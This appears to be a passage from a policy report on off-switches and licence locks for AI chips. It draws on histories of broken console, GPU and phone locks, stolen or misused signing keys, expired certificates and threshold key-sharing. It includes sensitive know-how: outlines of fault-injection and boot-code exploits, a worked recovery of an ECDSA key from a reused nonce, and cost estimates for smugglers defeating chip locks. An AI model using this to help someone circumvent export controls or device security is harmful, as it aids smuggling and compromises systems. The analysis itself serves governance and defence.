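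A laboratory attack needs to succeed only once, on carefully prepared equipment, but a smuggler would have to repeat it on thousands of chips. At the 15 minutes reported for TEE.fail, 10,000 machines would take 2,500 hours, or about a month for ten technicians working eight hours a day. This estimate leaves out dismantling the machines, failed attempts and repairs. Nobody has published a measurement of how long such attacks take at industrial scale.

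Software attacks are much easier to repeat than physical ones. Once somebody has written a reliable program, running it on the 10,000th machine takes little more effort than running it on the second. Blaze expected the same of his forgery. An off-switch that resists attacks with a microscope but has a flaw in its start-up code could therefore fail on more machines than one that an expert can defeat with a day's work per chip.

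Even a slow and destructive physical attack could be worthwhile if the chips are valuable enough. Suppose each chip costs $30,000, each attack takes $1,000 of labour, and one attack in five destroys the chip. A smuggler who buys and attacks 10,000 chips would spend $310 million and end up with 8,000 that work, at $38,750 each. The lock would have raised the cost of a working chip by about 29%, a premium that a buyer with no legal supply might pay.

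## Deployed locks that their owners tried to break

Nobody has yet sold an AI chip with an off-switch, so nobody knows how long one would last against a buyer who wanted to disable it. But manufacturers have sold hundreds of millions of games consoles, graphics cards and phones with comparable locks, and some owners have tried for years to break those locks. These cases show how long some of the locks lasted and whether the manufacturer could repair them.

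Like a kill-switch, a console's lock works against the owner. The manufacturer makes the console run only programs it has signed, mainly to stop people from playing copied games. Breaking that restriction is called jailbreaking.

| Device | On sale | First public break | Time | Type of flaw | Could an update repair it? | Devices affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia RTX 3060 (mining limiter) | February 2021 | March 2021 | Under 1 month | Nvidia released a driver without the limiter | Not if the owner kept that driver | Potentially all cards then sold |
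| Nintendo Switch | March 2017 | April 2018 | 13 months | Programming error in permanent start-up code | No | All consoles then sold, roughly a tenth of the eventual total |
| Xbox One | November 2013 | March 2026 | 12 years 4 months | Voltage faults during permanent start-up code | No | Original 2013 model only; share unpublished |
| PlayStation 5 | November 2020 | September 2026 (first widespread break) | 5 years 10 months | Software flaw | Yes | Nearly all consoles with firmware 7.00 to 13.60 |
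| Nintendo Switch 2 | June 2025 | October 2026 (first broad break) | 16 months | Flaws in an app and a system component | Apparently yes | Consoles with the app; share unknown |
| iPhone (Activation Lock) | September 2013 | No single date | Unknown | Various workarounds | Depends on the workaround | Unknown |

### Nvidia's mining limiter

In 2021 people could earn the cryptocurrency Ether by mining, which meant having graphics cards make huge numbers of guesses at a mathematical puzzle. Nvidia wanted to keep its new RTX 3060 card for gamers, so it added a limiter that roughly halved the card's mining speed. Of the locks in the table, this one is closest to a lock on an AI chip, because Nvidia also makes AI chips, the hardware is similar, and the limiter restricted one use of the card while leaving the others at full speed.

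According to XDA Developers' *Ethereum mining restrictions on NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3060 unlocked*, an Nvidia representative said that a secure handshake between the RTX 3060's chip, firmware and driver (the program a computer uses to control the card) would stop owners from removing the Ethereum mining limiter. Nvidia also said that nobody could restore the mining speed by going back to an older driver.

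Within a month, news sites reported that someone had removed the limiter. The first accounts described a modified driver and firmware, but bit-tech's *GeForce RTX 3060 hash rate unleashed by development driver* reports that the German site HardwareLuxx tried several combinations and found that owners only had to install Nvidia's latest driver for developers. In a test for Legit Reviews' *Mistake Enables Full GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining*, one card went from just under 22 million guesses a second to just under 42 million with only the driver changed. Nvidia admitted in a statement, quoted in AnandTech's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, that the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development" that removed the limiter in some configurations.

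Nvidia itself released the unlocked driver, so nobody had to defeat the handshake. The barrier against older drivers didn't stop it because it was newer. Nvidia removed the driver from its website, but Notebookcheck found copies still free to download. Petrie expected firmware licensing to have the same problem.

Nvidia then sold revised cards with a stronger limiter. Third-party mining programs recovered part of the lost speed during 2021, and in May 2022 the mining company NiceHash announced one that recovered all of it. Ethereum, the network behind Ether, stopped using mining that September, which made the limiter obsolete.

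A chipmaker's engineers need unlocked software to test their products, so an AI chip with a licence check would carry the same risk of a leak. The maker could reduce that risk by making each unlocked version run only on a few test chips, identified by number. A leaked copy would then not work on any other chip unless the person who had it could change the number the chip reports.

### The Nintendo Switch

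The Switch contains another Nvidia product, the Tegra X1 processor. The processor's permanent start-up code includes a recovery mode that lets a factory or repair workshop load software over USB. This mode was supposed to accept only signed software. In *Vulnerability Disclosure* (2018), the security researcher Katherine Temkin explained that the code let the connected computer decide how much data to copy, and that the copying could happen before any signature check. An attacker could therefore take control of the processor by overwriting its working memory.

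Ordinary programs have defences that often limit the damage from a mistake like this, such as marking some areas of memory as data that the processor must never run. The Tegra's start-up code had none of them, and Temkin supposed that the designers had left them out to save space and keep the code simple. Simple code is easier to check, but without these defences one missed error was enough to break the lock.

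Nvidia could make small corrections to the start-up code in the factory, but burning a fuse at the end of production blocked further changes. Temkin therefore couldn't propose a repair for consoles already in people's homes. She didn't consider this bad design because, as Kotaku Australia quotes her arguing, if the code could be changed after sale, anyone with a powerful enough exploit could change it too. The sealed infusion pump posed the same dilemma.

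iPhone in Canada's *Security Researchers Find ‘Unpatchable’ Vulnerability in Nintendo Switch Consoles* put the number of vulnerable consoles at 14.8 million. Nintendo has since sold more than 150 million Switches, most of them with corrected processors. Le Comptoir du Hardware's *Pour jailbreaker la Switch 2, il a sorti Codex* (2026) explains that owners of the corrected versions have to install an extra chip to get the same result. So Nintendo contained the damage by selling so many more consoles, without repairing any of the old ones.

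That would be less comforting for an export-control authority. Smugglers could look for chips made before the correction, and a tenth of all production might be more than they needed. The flaw also exposed secrets burned into each processor. If AI chips leaked their device keys this way, the authority could revoke the keys of every vulnerable chip. But if it then refused to license any of those chips, every honest owner of an early chip would suffer a wrongful stop.

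### The Xbox One

In March 2026, the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen showed at the RE//verse conference how he had taken control of the Xbox One from its first instructions onward. For twelve years, the console had been the standard example of a consumer lock that nobody could break. The attack works only on the original 2013 model, and TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* calls it impractical for widespread use.

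A smaller break in 2024 had given owners full control of the compartment that runs ordinary apps, but games run in a different compartment and stayed protected. In *Xbox Series X New Kernel Exploit Collateral Damage Released Online*, De Meo relays one developer's statement that this wasn't a jailbreak, because Microsoft's official developer mode already gave access to the same environment. Microsoft closed the flaw with an update and withdrew the app that the attack had used (Xbox One Research, 2024).

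Microsoft designed the Xbox One on the assumption that its owner would attack it with tools. The first Xbox, released in 2001, sent its secret start-up code unencrypted along wires where cheap custom hardware could read it. Microsoft engineer Tony Chen told a security conference that the Xbox One team treated everything read from the disk, the flash storage and even the main memory as untrustworthy (Chen 2019, *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*). TEE.fail and DDRop attacked servers through their memory.

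Microsoft's second choice was to make most breaks temporary. According to Gaasedelen's abstract, *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), Microsoft protected and signed each layer of software separately and tied it to encryption keys that changed between versions. An attacker who broke one version couldn't use that knowledge to decrypt or run the next. The start-up code was the only critical piece that didn't work this way, because nobody could replace it.

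Microsoft therefore made that code small and unusually hard to disturb. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* describes about 19 kilobytes of instructions, with random delays to make attacks hard to time and no working connection for watching the code run. Gaasedelen had to build his own instruments to infer what the processor was doing from its power use and other faint signals.

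His attack, a form of fault injection, needs two brief voltage drops during one start-up. One keeps the memory protection from switching on, and the other diverts the processor to data he had supplied. Each works about once in 100 attempts, so both work together about once in 10,000. If a restart took five seconds, the average wait would be about 14 hours. That excludes the time needed to find the right settings, which took millions of restarts. Later attackers can copy the settings, so they would have much less work. TechSpot mentions speculation that somebody will build an add-on chip to automate the attack.

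Design may not be the only reason the lock lasted. Commenters on Hacker News point out that many of the console's games also ran on ordinary PCs, where they were easier to pirate, and that developer mode let hobbyists run their own software without breaking anything. Anonymous forum comments are weak evidence, but the explanation is plausible, and the twelve years alone don't show whether the lock was strong or few experts were interested in breaking it. The difference matters for AI chips because experts would still want to break them even if engineers copied Microsoft's design.

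Poor design seems to explain many of the failures. In *SoK*, a review of attacks on circuit boards, Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor argue that implementation errors and poor security architecture made possible the add-on chips that unlocked earlier consoles. They complain that researchers cite these chips to justify new tamper sensors but neglect those causes.

### Attacks with AI assistance

The Switch 2 went on sale in June 2025 with stronger security than its predecessor. In October 2026 the researcher Sammy Hajhamid published the first software attack that let owners run a wide range of their own programs on it. Infobae's *Un hacker desbloqueó la Nintendo Switch 2 por primera vez* (2026) describes how he connected an old and a new console to devices that let Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, press buttons and see the screen. When a console crashed, a smart light switch pressed its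 power button. Codex first tried the console's web browser without success, then found an error in a $25 programming app from Nintendo's shop. The project took about two weeks.

According to Le Comptoir du Hardware, the jailbreak didn't reach the core of the operating system or run copies of commercial games, and it disappeared whenever the console restarted. The app soon vanished from Nintendo's shop, and Doolan (2026) added in November, in *Switch 2 Supposedly Jailbroken Via Software-Only Exploit*, that a system update had apparently closed the hole. BuzzArena's *Il demande à Codex de jailbreak la Switch 2* reports that Nintendo's terms of use now allow it to make a console unusable if the owner gets around its protections. This is a kill-switch already in consumers' homes, and a mistaken detection would disable the console of an owner who had not broken the terms.

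Barr (2026) reports in *There's Only One Way the PS5 Jailbreak Wars Can End* that a jailbreak in September 2026 worked on practically any PlayStation 5 within a wide range of firmware versions. Sony released an update that owners had to install before they could go online. On 19 October a hacker known as Gezine posted a video that seemed to show an updated console already jailbroken, and two days later Sony released another update.

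Barr blames amateurs with AI tools for the recent wave of breaks, but this is a journalist's impression rather than a measurement. Hajhamid's project is better evidence because he published the code, and Gezine, who had earlier found a Switch 2 flaw, reviewed his account and judged it legitimate. The project suggests that the older times in the table may overestimate how long new locks will last. An AI agent that can restart a console all night can do tedious searches with little human effort, and Gaasedelen's attack depended on such a search.

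Old locks can still be broken after the public loses interest in them. *How the Peer Pressure softmod broke the Xbox 360 after 20 years* (Rob, 2026) describes a new software break that lasts through restarts of the console, which Microsoft launched in 2005. Hackers had opened the Xbox 360 by other means many years before.

### Phone activation locks

Apple added Activation Lock to the iPhone in September 2013. A thief who erases a locked phone still can't use it without the owner's password. So the person trying to get past the lock is usually a criminal, and the lock succeeds if it makes stolen phones worth too little to steal, even if some attacks work.

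Suppose a working stolen phone sells for $300, a locked one sells for $50 as parts, and a thief can't tell which he is taking. A stolen phone then brings him $175 on average if half of all phones have the lock on, and $62.50 if 95% do. The share of owners who use the lock may therefore matter as much as its strength. Apple's lock was optional at first, and the company turned it on by default a year later. In August 2014, California passed a law requiring anti-theft locks to be on by default in new phones from July 2015 (Kopytoff, 2014).

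Consumer Reports surveys, cited by eWeek, estimated that the number of American smartphone theft victims fell by a third, from 3.1 million in 2013 to 2.1 million in 2014. But thefts had risen by 94% in 2013, which implies about 1.6 million victims in 2012, so the 2014 figure was still some 30% higher than two years earlier. The lock may not explain the drop, since an unusually bad year is often followed by a better one anyway. The lock was also still optional for most of 2014, and the California law had not taken effect.

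Smartphone robberies in San Francisco fell by 22% from 2015 to 2016 and were 50% below their 2013 level, according to ABC7 News' *Smartphone theft down in San Francisco thanks to recent state law* (2017). City officials credited the law. But MacSurfer points out that larceny of all kinds also fell by 8% from 2015 to 2016, and property crime by 9%. If phone robberies would have fallen by 8% anyway, a further drop of about 15% remains to be explained.

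The most informative comparison is between phones with and without the lock in the same city, New York. According to MacSurfer, iPhone thefts fell by 17% in the first five months of 2014, while thefts of Samsung phones, which had no such lock until April, rose by 51%. A general fall in crime can't easily explain a difference that large, but thieves may have switched brands. If they had previously stolen three iPhones for every Samsung, total thefts across the two brands would not have changed. Samsung phones may also have become more common. The figures come from a coalition of officials who were campaigning for the locks.

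Some of the benefit was probably real, since total phone robberies also fell. By February 2015, New York police had recorded 16% fewer phone robberies since the lock's introduction, and 25% fewer involving iPhones (WNYC's *Robbers Are Grabbing Fewer Smartphones* (2015)). Commsrisk summarises a Wall Street Journal review that found thefts had fallen in some cities after the locks arrived but not in others. Commsrisk adds that people can revive a disabled phone by reinstalling software. The evidence suggests the locks partly worked, but the size of their effect is uncertain because none of these studies assigned locks to phones at random.

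### How AI chips differ

Game consoles sell in the tens of millions to people with plenty of spare time, and only one of them needs to publish a way to break the lock. Few hobbyists own a $30,000 AI chip, so the likely attackers are smugglers and states, who can hire experts. Fewer people would search for flaws in these chips, but each could search harder, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

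Opening a chip would also be worth more than the price of some games, so attackers could put up with much slower methods. If each attempt were as likely to succeed as on the Xbox One, a chip that needed a minute to restart would take about a week to open. That is too slow for most players, but a smuggler with 1,000 automated rigs could open 10,000 chips in about ten weeks. This estimate assumes that the chips are no better protected than a 2013 console and that the same settings work on every chip.

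Some breaks would also be more convenient on AI chips. According to fail0verflow's *ShofEL2, a Tegra X1 and Nintendo Switch exploit*, the Switch flaw has to be exploited again every time the console starts. This is a nuisance on a portable device, but a data centre can leave its machines running for months, so it would rarely have to repeat a similar exploit.

Ongoing support gives the chipmaker some leverage. Sony can push owners to install its latest firmware by keeping those who don't offline, and the maker of an AI chip could refuse drivers, repairs and technical help to anyone without a licence. This would hurt a buyer who wanted new features, but it would have little effect on one who was content to keep a working version until the chips needed replacing, just as miners could keep Nvidia's faulty driver.

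A chipmaker may also have less reason than a console maker to build a strong lock. Console makers lose game sales to piracy, so Microsoft had commercial reasons to spend money on the Xbox One's lock. A chipmaker gets paid for a chip even if a smuggler later resells it, and a lock could drive away foreign customers. Unless the law requires a strong lock, the chipmaker might prefer a cheap one.

### Breaks that nobody announces

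The dates in the table are of first publication, and somebody may have broken each lock earlier. In the case of the Switch, when Temkin's findings came out in April 2018, the group fail0verflow was near the end of the 90 days it had allowed for a repair. Softpedia's *An unpatchable flaw was found in Nvidia Tegra X1 chip* concluded that Temkin and fail0verflow had found the same flaw. A third group was already advertising a break for sale. Temkin gave this as a reason for publishing quickly, since secrecy was then helping only the people who held the exploit.

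Some hackers delay publication because published flaws are soon repaired. After Hajhamid released his Switch 2 attack, Gezine congratulated him but thought it "too early to burn the exploit". Smugglers would have an even stronger reason to keep quiet, because their break would stay useful only as long as the authority believed the lock was working.

Locks that hold are also hard to find in the record, since few journalists write about devices that nobody has broken. The Xbox One became famous because it was an exception among consoles. Its successors, the Xbox Series X and S, have had no widespread jailbreak since 2020, but Barr mentions them mainly as a contrast with the PlayStation, adding "at least not yet". Many payment terminals, car parts and set-top boxes may have resisted attack without anyone reporting it, or failed without anyone noticing.

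These gaps rule out any useful estimate of time to failure. The five dated cases have a median of 16 months and a mean of about 50, but removing the Xbox One alone cuts the mean to about 25. The figures also depend on what counts as a break. In June 2025, the month the Switch 2 went on sale, a researcher got it to display his own content, and counting that would cut its time from 16 months to less than one. The cases were chosen because they are well documented, and famous cases tend to be better documented.

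These cases do show a range of survival times. One lock failed in under a month through its maker's own mistake, and another went more than twelve years without a published break. To estimate a failure rate, a researcher would have to list every lock of a given kind at launch, before knowing which would become famous, and follow them all, including those still unbroken at the end. Even that would measure only the time to a public break, so a licensing authority would still need its own way to detect chips running without permission.

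## Signing keys: records of theft, misuse, loss and expiry

Every chip accepts a correctly signed licence, whoever signed it, so somebody with a copy of the signing key doesn't have to attack the hardware as the people who unlocked the Switch and the Xbox One did. A thief could sign licences for 10,000 chips on a laptop in less than a minute.

A signing key can be as short as 32 bytes, which fits on a slip of paper. A thief who copies it leaves the original in place, so the authority may not notice the theft.

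An authority can also misuse its key, either by signing something it should have refused or by signing in a way that reveals the key. If it loses the key, nobody can sign anything. The key can expire because devices often rely on a certificate, a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular party, and most certificates have an end date.

A deadman's switch stops a chip unless it keeps receiving signed licences. Someone who steals the signing key can issue those licences and keep any chip running, including chips that should stop. If the key is lost or expires, honest users' chips stop when their last licences run out. If the switch instead waits for a signed "off" command, a thief can stop honest users' chips, and an authority that has lost its key can't stop any chip.

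### Firmware keys stolen from MSI

In March 2023 attackers broke into MSI, a Taiwanese maker of gaming PCs and motherboards, and an extortion group later published the stolen files. On 5 May Alex Matrosov, founder of the security company Binarly, announced that the files contained private signing keys. The thieves had held the keys for one to two months by then. Binarly's *Leaked MSI Source Code with Intel OEM Keys* (2023) reports firmware keys for 57 products and Intel Boot Guard keys for 166. Dark Reading's *Leak of Intel Boot Guard Keys Could Have Security Repercussions for Years* gives the Boot Guard figure as 116, as do other press reports.

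Boot Guard checks a PC's firmware against a public key whose fingerprint the manufacturer has burned into fuses. Anyone with the matching private key can sign altered firmware that the PC will accept. The fingerprint is permanent, so the manufacturer can't replace the key. "Keys are very hard to revoke or change," Matrosov told Duo. Binarly wrote that revoking such a key can take years or be impossible by design.

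Binarly also compared the firmware on MSI's website with earlier releases and found no malicious code. That is fairly good evidence that the intruders didn't tamper with MSI's own downloads, but somebody could still have used the keys to sign malicious firmware for a particular victim.

The damage spread beyond MSI because manufacturers share keys. The stolen files included a debugging key that Binarly found on devices from HP, Lenovo and three smaller companies. After an earlier leak of Lenovo firmware in September 2022, Binarly found one of the leaked Boot Guard keys in products from Intel and Supermicro.

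A leak like MSI's would also defeat the firmware licensing that Petrie first proposed for AI chips, because owners could use the leaked key to sign firmware with no licence check.

### Test keys in finished products

American Megatrends International (AMI) writes firmware that many PC makers adapt for their own machines. It included a test key in its sample code and labelled the certificate "DO NOT TRUST", apparently expecting each maker to replace the key before selling any machines. Many makers sold PCs with the test key anyway, a problem that Binarly named PKfail.

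The Platform Key is the top-level key in Secure Boot, the system that decides what software a PC may run before Windows starts. Its holder can approve a second key, and the holder of that key can edit the lists of allowed and forbidden software. Anyone with the private half of the Platform Key and administrator access to the PC can therefore add any program to the allowed list.

Binarly's *PKfail* (2024) examined tens of thousands of firmware images from the previous decade and found untrusted test keys in more than 10% of them. It found 22 different keys, one of which protected both gaming laptops and servers. The oldest affected firmware dated from May 2012 and the newest from June 2024, a month before publication. Binarly eventually listed almost 900 affected device models.

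A key shared by so many companies was a poor secret even before it was published. Binarly dates the leak to 2022, when someone who seems to have worked for a contract manufacturer posted source code publicly on GitHub. The code included the private half of one Platform Key, in a file protected by a four-character password. If the password could contain any of the 95 characters on an American keyboard, there were 95⁴ ≈ 81 million possibilities, which a program making a million guesses a second could try in about 81 seconds.

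The files stayed public for at least four months, and it took five months for all the copies on GitHub to disappear. Binarly believes it was the first to report what they contained, in 2024. Security researchers had known about the test keys in general since 2016. The number of affected firmware images fell between 2017 and 2020 and then rose again, and Binarly suggests this was because the industry forgot about the problem.

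Revocation is possible here because the Platform Key is in rewritable memory. CERT/CC, which coordinates responses to security flaws, tells owners to install the manufacturer's latest firmware or use a tool from Microsoft and its partners that replaces the test key. Each PC needs its own update, so the remedy depends on owners wanting it. Most PC owners have good reason to, since Secure Boot protects them from malicious software. But the owner of a smuggled chip would not want to replace a compromised key that let them bypass the chip's restrictions.

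### The Microsoft key

The most thorough public investigation of a stolen signing key is the US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board, a government body, interviewed 20 organisations and had Microsoft's cooperation. It found that Storm-0558, a Chinese espionage group, had used a Microsoft key to forge tokens, the signed messages an email server accepts as proof that a user has logged in. From May 2023 the group read the mail of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, including the US Secretary of Commerce, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

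Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021. It replaced keys of this kind by hand until 2021, when a replacement caused a major outage and it stopped replacing them to avoid another. It also had no automatic alert for old keys still in use. The key therefore remained useful to a thief long after it should have been retired.

The stolen key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in the code that checked tokens let it open business and government mailboxes too. The Board concluded that the group could have read essentially any account on the service.

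Microsoft learned of the intrusion from the State Department, whose analysts noticed unusual access to mailboxes on 15 June and contacted the company the next day. They could see it because the department paid extra for detailed logs and had written its own rule for searching them. The Board says that Microsoft invalidated the key on 24 June, but also that the company recognised the forged tokens only on 26 June. By 27 June Microsoft had also cleared stored data that might have kept old tokens working. The hackers soon went back to phishing the same accounts, which is good evidence that the revocation worked.

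It is still unknown how long the intruders had held Microsoft's signing key. Microsoft pursued 46 hypotheses, including one that the intruders had used a quantum computer, and nine months later it still could not explain the theft. In September 2023 it announced that the key had probably leaked through a file saved during a system crash. It found no such file, told the Board in November that the announcement was wrong, and corrected it publicly only in March 2024. The same group had been inside Microsoft's corporate network between April and August 2021. If the group took the key then, the theft went unnoticed for about two years, but Microsoft has no direct evidence linking the two intrusions.

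### Signatures that reveal the key

An authority can also expose its own signing key by generating signatures incorrectly. Sony signed PlayStation 3 software with ECDSA, a signature scheme that needs a fresh secret number *k* for every signature. In December 2010, at a hackers' conference in Berlin, the group fail0verflow showed that Sony had used the same *k* each time, which exposed the private key.

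Let *d* be the signing key, *z* the fingerprint of the message, and *n* a large public number. A signature consists of two numbers, *r* and *s*. The signer computes *r* from *k* alone, and then computes

*s* = (*z* + *rd*) / *k* (mod *n*)

where "mod *n*" means that only the remainder after division by *n* counts. An observer knows everything in this equation except *k* and *d*. One equation isn't enough to find two unknowns, so a single signature is safe. If the signer uses *k* again, *r* comes out the same, which makes the mistake easy to spot, and the observer now has two equations:

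*s*₁*k* = *z*₁ + *rd*
*s*₂*k* = *z*₂ + *rd*

Subtracting one from the other removes *d* and leaves

*k* = (*z*₁ − *z*₂) / (*s*₁ − *s*₂) (mod *n*)

and then

*d* = (*s*₁*k* − *z*₁) / *r* (mod *n*)

In an example with small numbers, *n* = 101 and *r* = 5. One message has *z* = 20 and *s* = 76, and another has *z* = 61 and *s* = 71. Subtracting gives 5*k* = −41. Since −41 and 60 leave the same remainder when divided by 101, *k* = 12. Then 5*d* = 76 × 12 − 20 = 892, which leaves the same remainder as 185, so the signing key *d* is 37. In real signatures *n* has dozens of digits, but a computer still finds the key almost at once.

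The console had been on sale for four years by then. Sony changed its keys through updates in 2011, but owners who kept the older system software could still run anything they signed themselves.

A licensing authority would sign far more messages than Sony did, so it would have more chances to repeat the number *k*. If a faulty generator produced only 40 unpredictable bits for each *k*, the authority would have an even chance of using some *k* twice after about 1.2 million signatures. Petrie's design requires one signature for each security block, so a single renewal for 123 chips with 10,000 blocks each would require that many signatures.

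The standard remedy is to calculate *k* from the message and the signing key with a fixed formula, so that different messages get different numbers without any randomness. This doesn't prevent the other kind of misuse, in which the authority produces a valid signature for something it should have refused, for example when a clerk is deceived into licensing a smuggled chip.

### Revoking a key on a chip

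Microsoft could revoke its key within two weeks of the State Department's warning because it ran the servers that checked the tokens. Revoking AMI's test key depends on the owner of each PC that has it, and MSI's Boot Guard keys may never be revoked on the PCs that use them.

AI chips with an off-switch would probably have the same problem as MSI's products. Petrie proposes building the authority's public key into the circuit itself so that no one can misconfigure it after manufacture, but the authority then couldn't make existing chips reject the matching signing key if it leaked.

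A designer could instead build two public keys into each chip and keep the second signing key in a vault. After a theft, the authority would use the second key to sign an order telling chips to ignore the first. Honest owners would pass the order on. A smuggler with a supply of forged licences would block it, as he would block an "off" command.

The remaining option is to make keys expire inside the chip. For instance, a chip could accept a key only for its first year of operation, measured in clock cycles, and then require a new one signed with the vault key. Forged licences would stop working within a year of use, even on a chip that never went online. But every year the authority would have to get a new key to every honest owner before the old one expired.

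The authority would also have to notice that its key had been stolen. The State Department detected Storm-0558 because the forged tokens passed through servers that kept logs. A chip running on forged licences need not contact the authority at all, so the authority could not easily tell it from a chip in storage.

### When certificates run out

On 9 March 2025, owners of the second-generation Chromecast, a Google device that plays video from a phone on a television, and of the Chromecast Audio found that their phones rejected the devices as untrusted. A certificate that Google had issued ten years earlier had expired. The hardware still worked, and nobody had decided to switch it off. Google warned owners not to reset their devices and began distributing a repair within days, but owners who had already reset theirs had to wait longer.

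The same accident could stop a data centre. When chip 4711 requests a licence, the authority checks its attestation, and that check may rely on a certificate from the factory. If the certificate expired, the authority's server would reject every untampered chip of that model, and each would stop when its current licence ran out.

Microsoft's 2011 Secure Boot certificates caused less disruption when they expired. Microsoft (2025) gives the dates as 24 June, 27 June and 19 October 2026. PCs without the 2023 replacements still start, as Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026) had said they would, but they no longer receive fixes for flaws in the start-up process. Maldonado (2026), in *Los certificados Secure Boot de Windows caducan y la seguridad se resiente*, described the same situation after the last date had passed. PC firmware generally ignores a certificate's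 expiry date when it checks a signature. This is sensible, because a flat clock battery can leave a PC's date wrong by years.

A device that ignores expiry dates will accept a stolen key even after its certificate has expired. One of AMI's test certificates expired in November 2021, but Binarly found it in firmware released in June 2024, where it was still as useful to an attacker as before.

Replacing the certificates caused more trouble than their expiry. A Microsoft director called it "one of the largest coordinated security maintenance efforts across the Windows ecosystem" in Help Net Security's *Microsoft begins Secure Boot certificate update for Windows devices* (2026). Microsoft had spent most of two years introducing the new certificates in stages. By June, the great majority of supported consumer PCs that Microsoft had data on either had them or would soon get them automatically,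 according to Windows Latest's *Microsoft released the Windows 11 Secure Boot update for all PCs* (2026).

Some business PCs fared worse. Windows Latest's *HP admits its latest BIOS update is bricking Windows 11* (2026) describes firmware from April that made HP machines require a recovery key at every restart, and other HP machines that froze at the start-up logo. The recovery key was required by BitLocker, which encrypts the disk and releases its key only if measurements of the start-up process match those it recorded earlier. This check is meant to protect against tampering, but the new firmware changed the measurements, so BitLocker locked out the rightful owners.

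*Watch out Windows users, a Secure Boot update has been blocked* (Collins, 2026) reports that in July Microsoft blocked the certificate update on some devices because it was failing. At a public question session that month, a man who managed more than 7,000 HP laptops said that installing the certificates still triggered the recovery screen in his tests. Another administrator had about 700 laptops on which one of the new keys would not install. Windows Latest's *Microsoft admits it can't fix Windows 11 Secure Boot problems* (2026) adds that HP removed some 2018 models from its list of supported machines because their memory had no room for the new certificates. The administrators came looking for help, so their complaints show what can go wrong but not how often.

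Dell is not supplying the new certificates for devices whose support ended before 2026, according to Kundu in *Microsoft's Windows Secure Boot certificates just expired*. Windows Report's *Windows Secure Boot Certificates Expire in 2026, Microsoft Warns of Update Risks* warns that even a PC with the new certificates may fail to start if its firmware returns to its original settings.

Missing the next deadline could have worse consequences. Supported PCs that get their updates directly from Microsoft may lose access to Windows Update unless they have certain patches by 17 May or 19 June 2027, according to Windows Forum's *Windows Update Certificate Expiry in 2027* (2026). Their owners would then be unable to download the repair in the usual way. The same problem could arise if an authority let its licence server's certificate expire and the chips needed a working connection to that server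 to learn about the new certificate.

Microsoft had fifteen years' notice of the expiry date, could update most of the PCs directly, and had customers who wanted the update, but some PCs never got it. AI chips that enforced the expiry date would have stopped working if they had missed the update.

### Lost keys and quorums

In November 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research, a professional body for cryptographers, had to abandon its annual election because nobody could decrypt the result. It had divided the decryption key among three trustees and needed all three parts, but one trustee had lost his. When the association repeated the election, it required only two of the three parts.

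Losing a key would be far more disruptive for a licensing authority. If licences last seven days, every compliant chip would stop working within a week of the loss. Backup copies reduce the risk of loss but increase the risk of theft.

A quorum reduces both risks. In a three-of-five scheme, five holders each have a share of the key, any three can sign together, and any two learn nothing. One way to make the shares is to draw a random parabola that crosses the vertical axis at a height equal to the key. Each holder gets one point on the curve. Three points determine a parabola, so three holders can work out where it crosses the axis. Infinitely many parabolas pass through any two points, so two holders have no clue. (Real schemes use remainders, as ECDSA does, and can produce a signature without ever assembling the whole key.)

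Let *p* be the chance that a thief gets a given share and *q* the chance that its holder loses it, and suppose that all these events are independent. With *n* holders and a quorum of *m*, a thief needs at least *m* shares, and the authority loses the key if at least *n* − *m* + 1 shares disappear:

P(theft) = Σ C(*n*, *i*) *p*ⁱ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = *m* to *n*

P(loss) = Σ C(*n*, *i*) *q*ⁱ(1 − *q*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = *n* − *m* + 1 to *n*

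Here C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* holders out of *n*. For illustration, the table assumes five holders, with a 1% chance of theft and a 2% chance of loss for each share.

| Shares needed to sign | Chance that a thief can sign | Chance that nobody can sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 4.9% | 0.0000003% |
| 2 of 5 | 0.1% | 0.00008% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.001% | 0.008% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.000005% | 0.4% |
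| 5 of 5 | 0.00000001% | 9.6% |

A single holder would face a 1% chance of theft and a 2% chance of loss. Requiring three of five holders makes both much less likely. Requiring all five makes the chance of theft negligible, but a loss by any one holder would then stop every chip the authority has licensed, and the chance of that is almost 10%.

The small numbers assume that each share is stolen independently of the others, which is rarely true of real holders. Suppose two of the five work for the same company and keep their shares in the same safe. A burglar who opens it needs only one more share, and the chance of theft rises from 0.001% to 0.03%. If all five use the same signing software, and it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a flaw that exposes every share, the chance of theft is about 0.1%, a hundred times the figure in the table. Recruiting more holders would not reduce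 it.

Thieves can also exploit the software that keyholders share, without stealing any keys. In February 2025 they stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from Bybit, an exchange where several people had to approve each large transfer. The thieves had altered the program that displayed the transfers, so the approvers saw what seemed to be a routine payment and signed away the money.

Collusion is harder to quantify because a holder's honesty isn't a matter of chance. Three holders might agree to license a smuggler's chips for a bribe. If one government appoints three of the five holders, it can act alone, and a foreign buyer would be right to count those three as one holder.

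Five people can't gather to approve every licence, because an authority with 100,000 chips that renew daily must sign more than one licence a second. The practical solution is for a quorum of three to meet once a month, say, and certify a working key that a server uses until the next meeting. A thief who steals the working key can use it for a month at most, if the chips enforce its end date. But if fewer than three holders can meet in time, because of a war or a court order, the working key expires and the chips stop.

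### Nvidia's objection

In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (2025), Nvidia argues against building kill-switches into its chips. It calls hard-coded, single-point controls "always a bad idea" and says that a kill-switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It compares a chip with a remote off-switch to a car whose dealer keeps a control for the parking brake. It also points out that hospital scanners and air-traffic radar systems use its processors. Nvidia prefers several layers of protection, so that no single flaw can shut a system down, and cites the failure of the Clipper chip as a warning.

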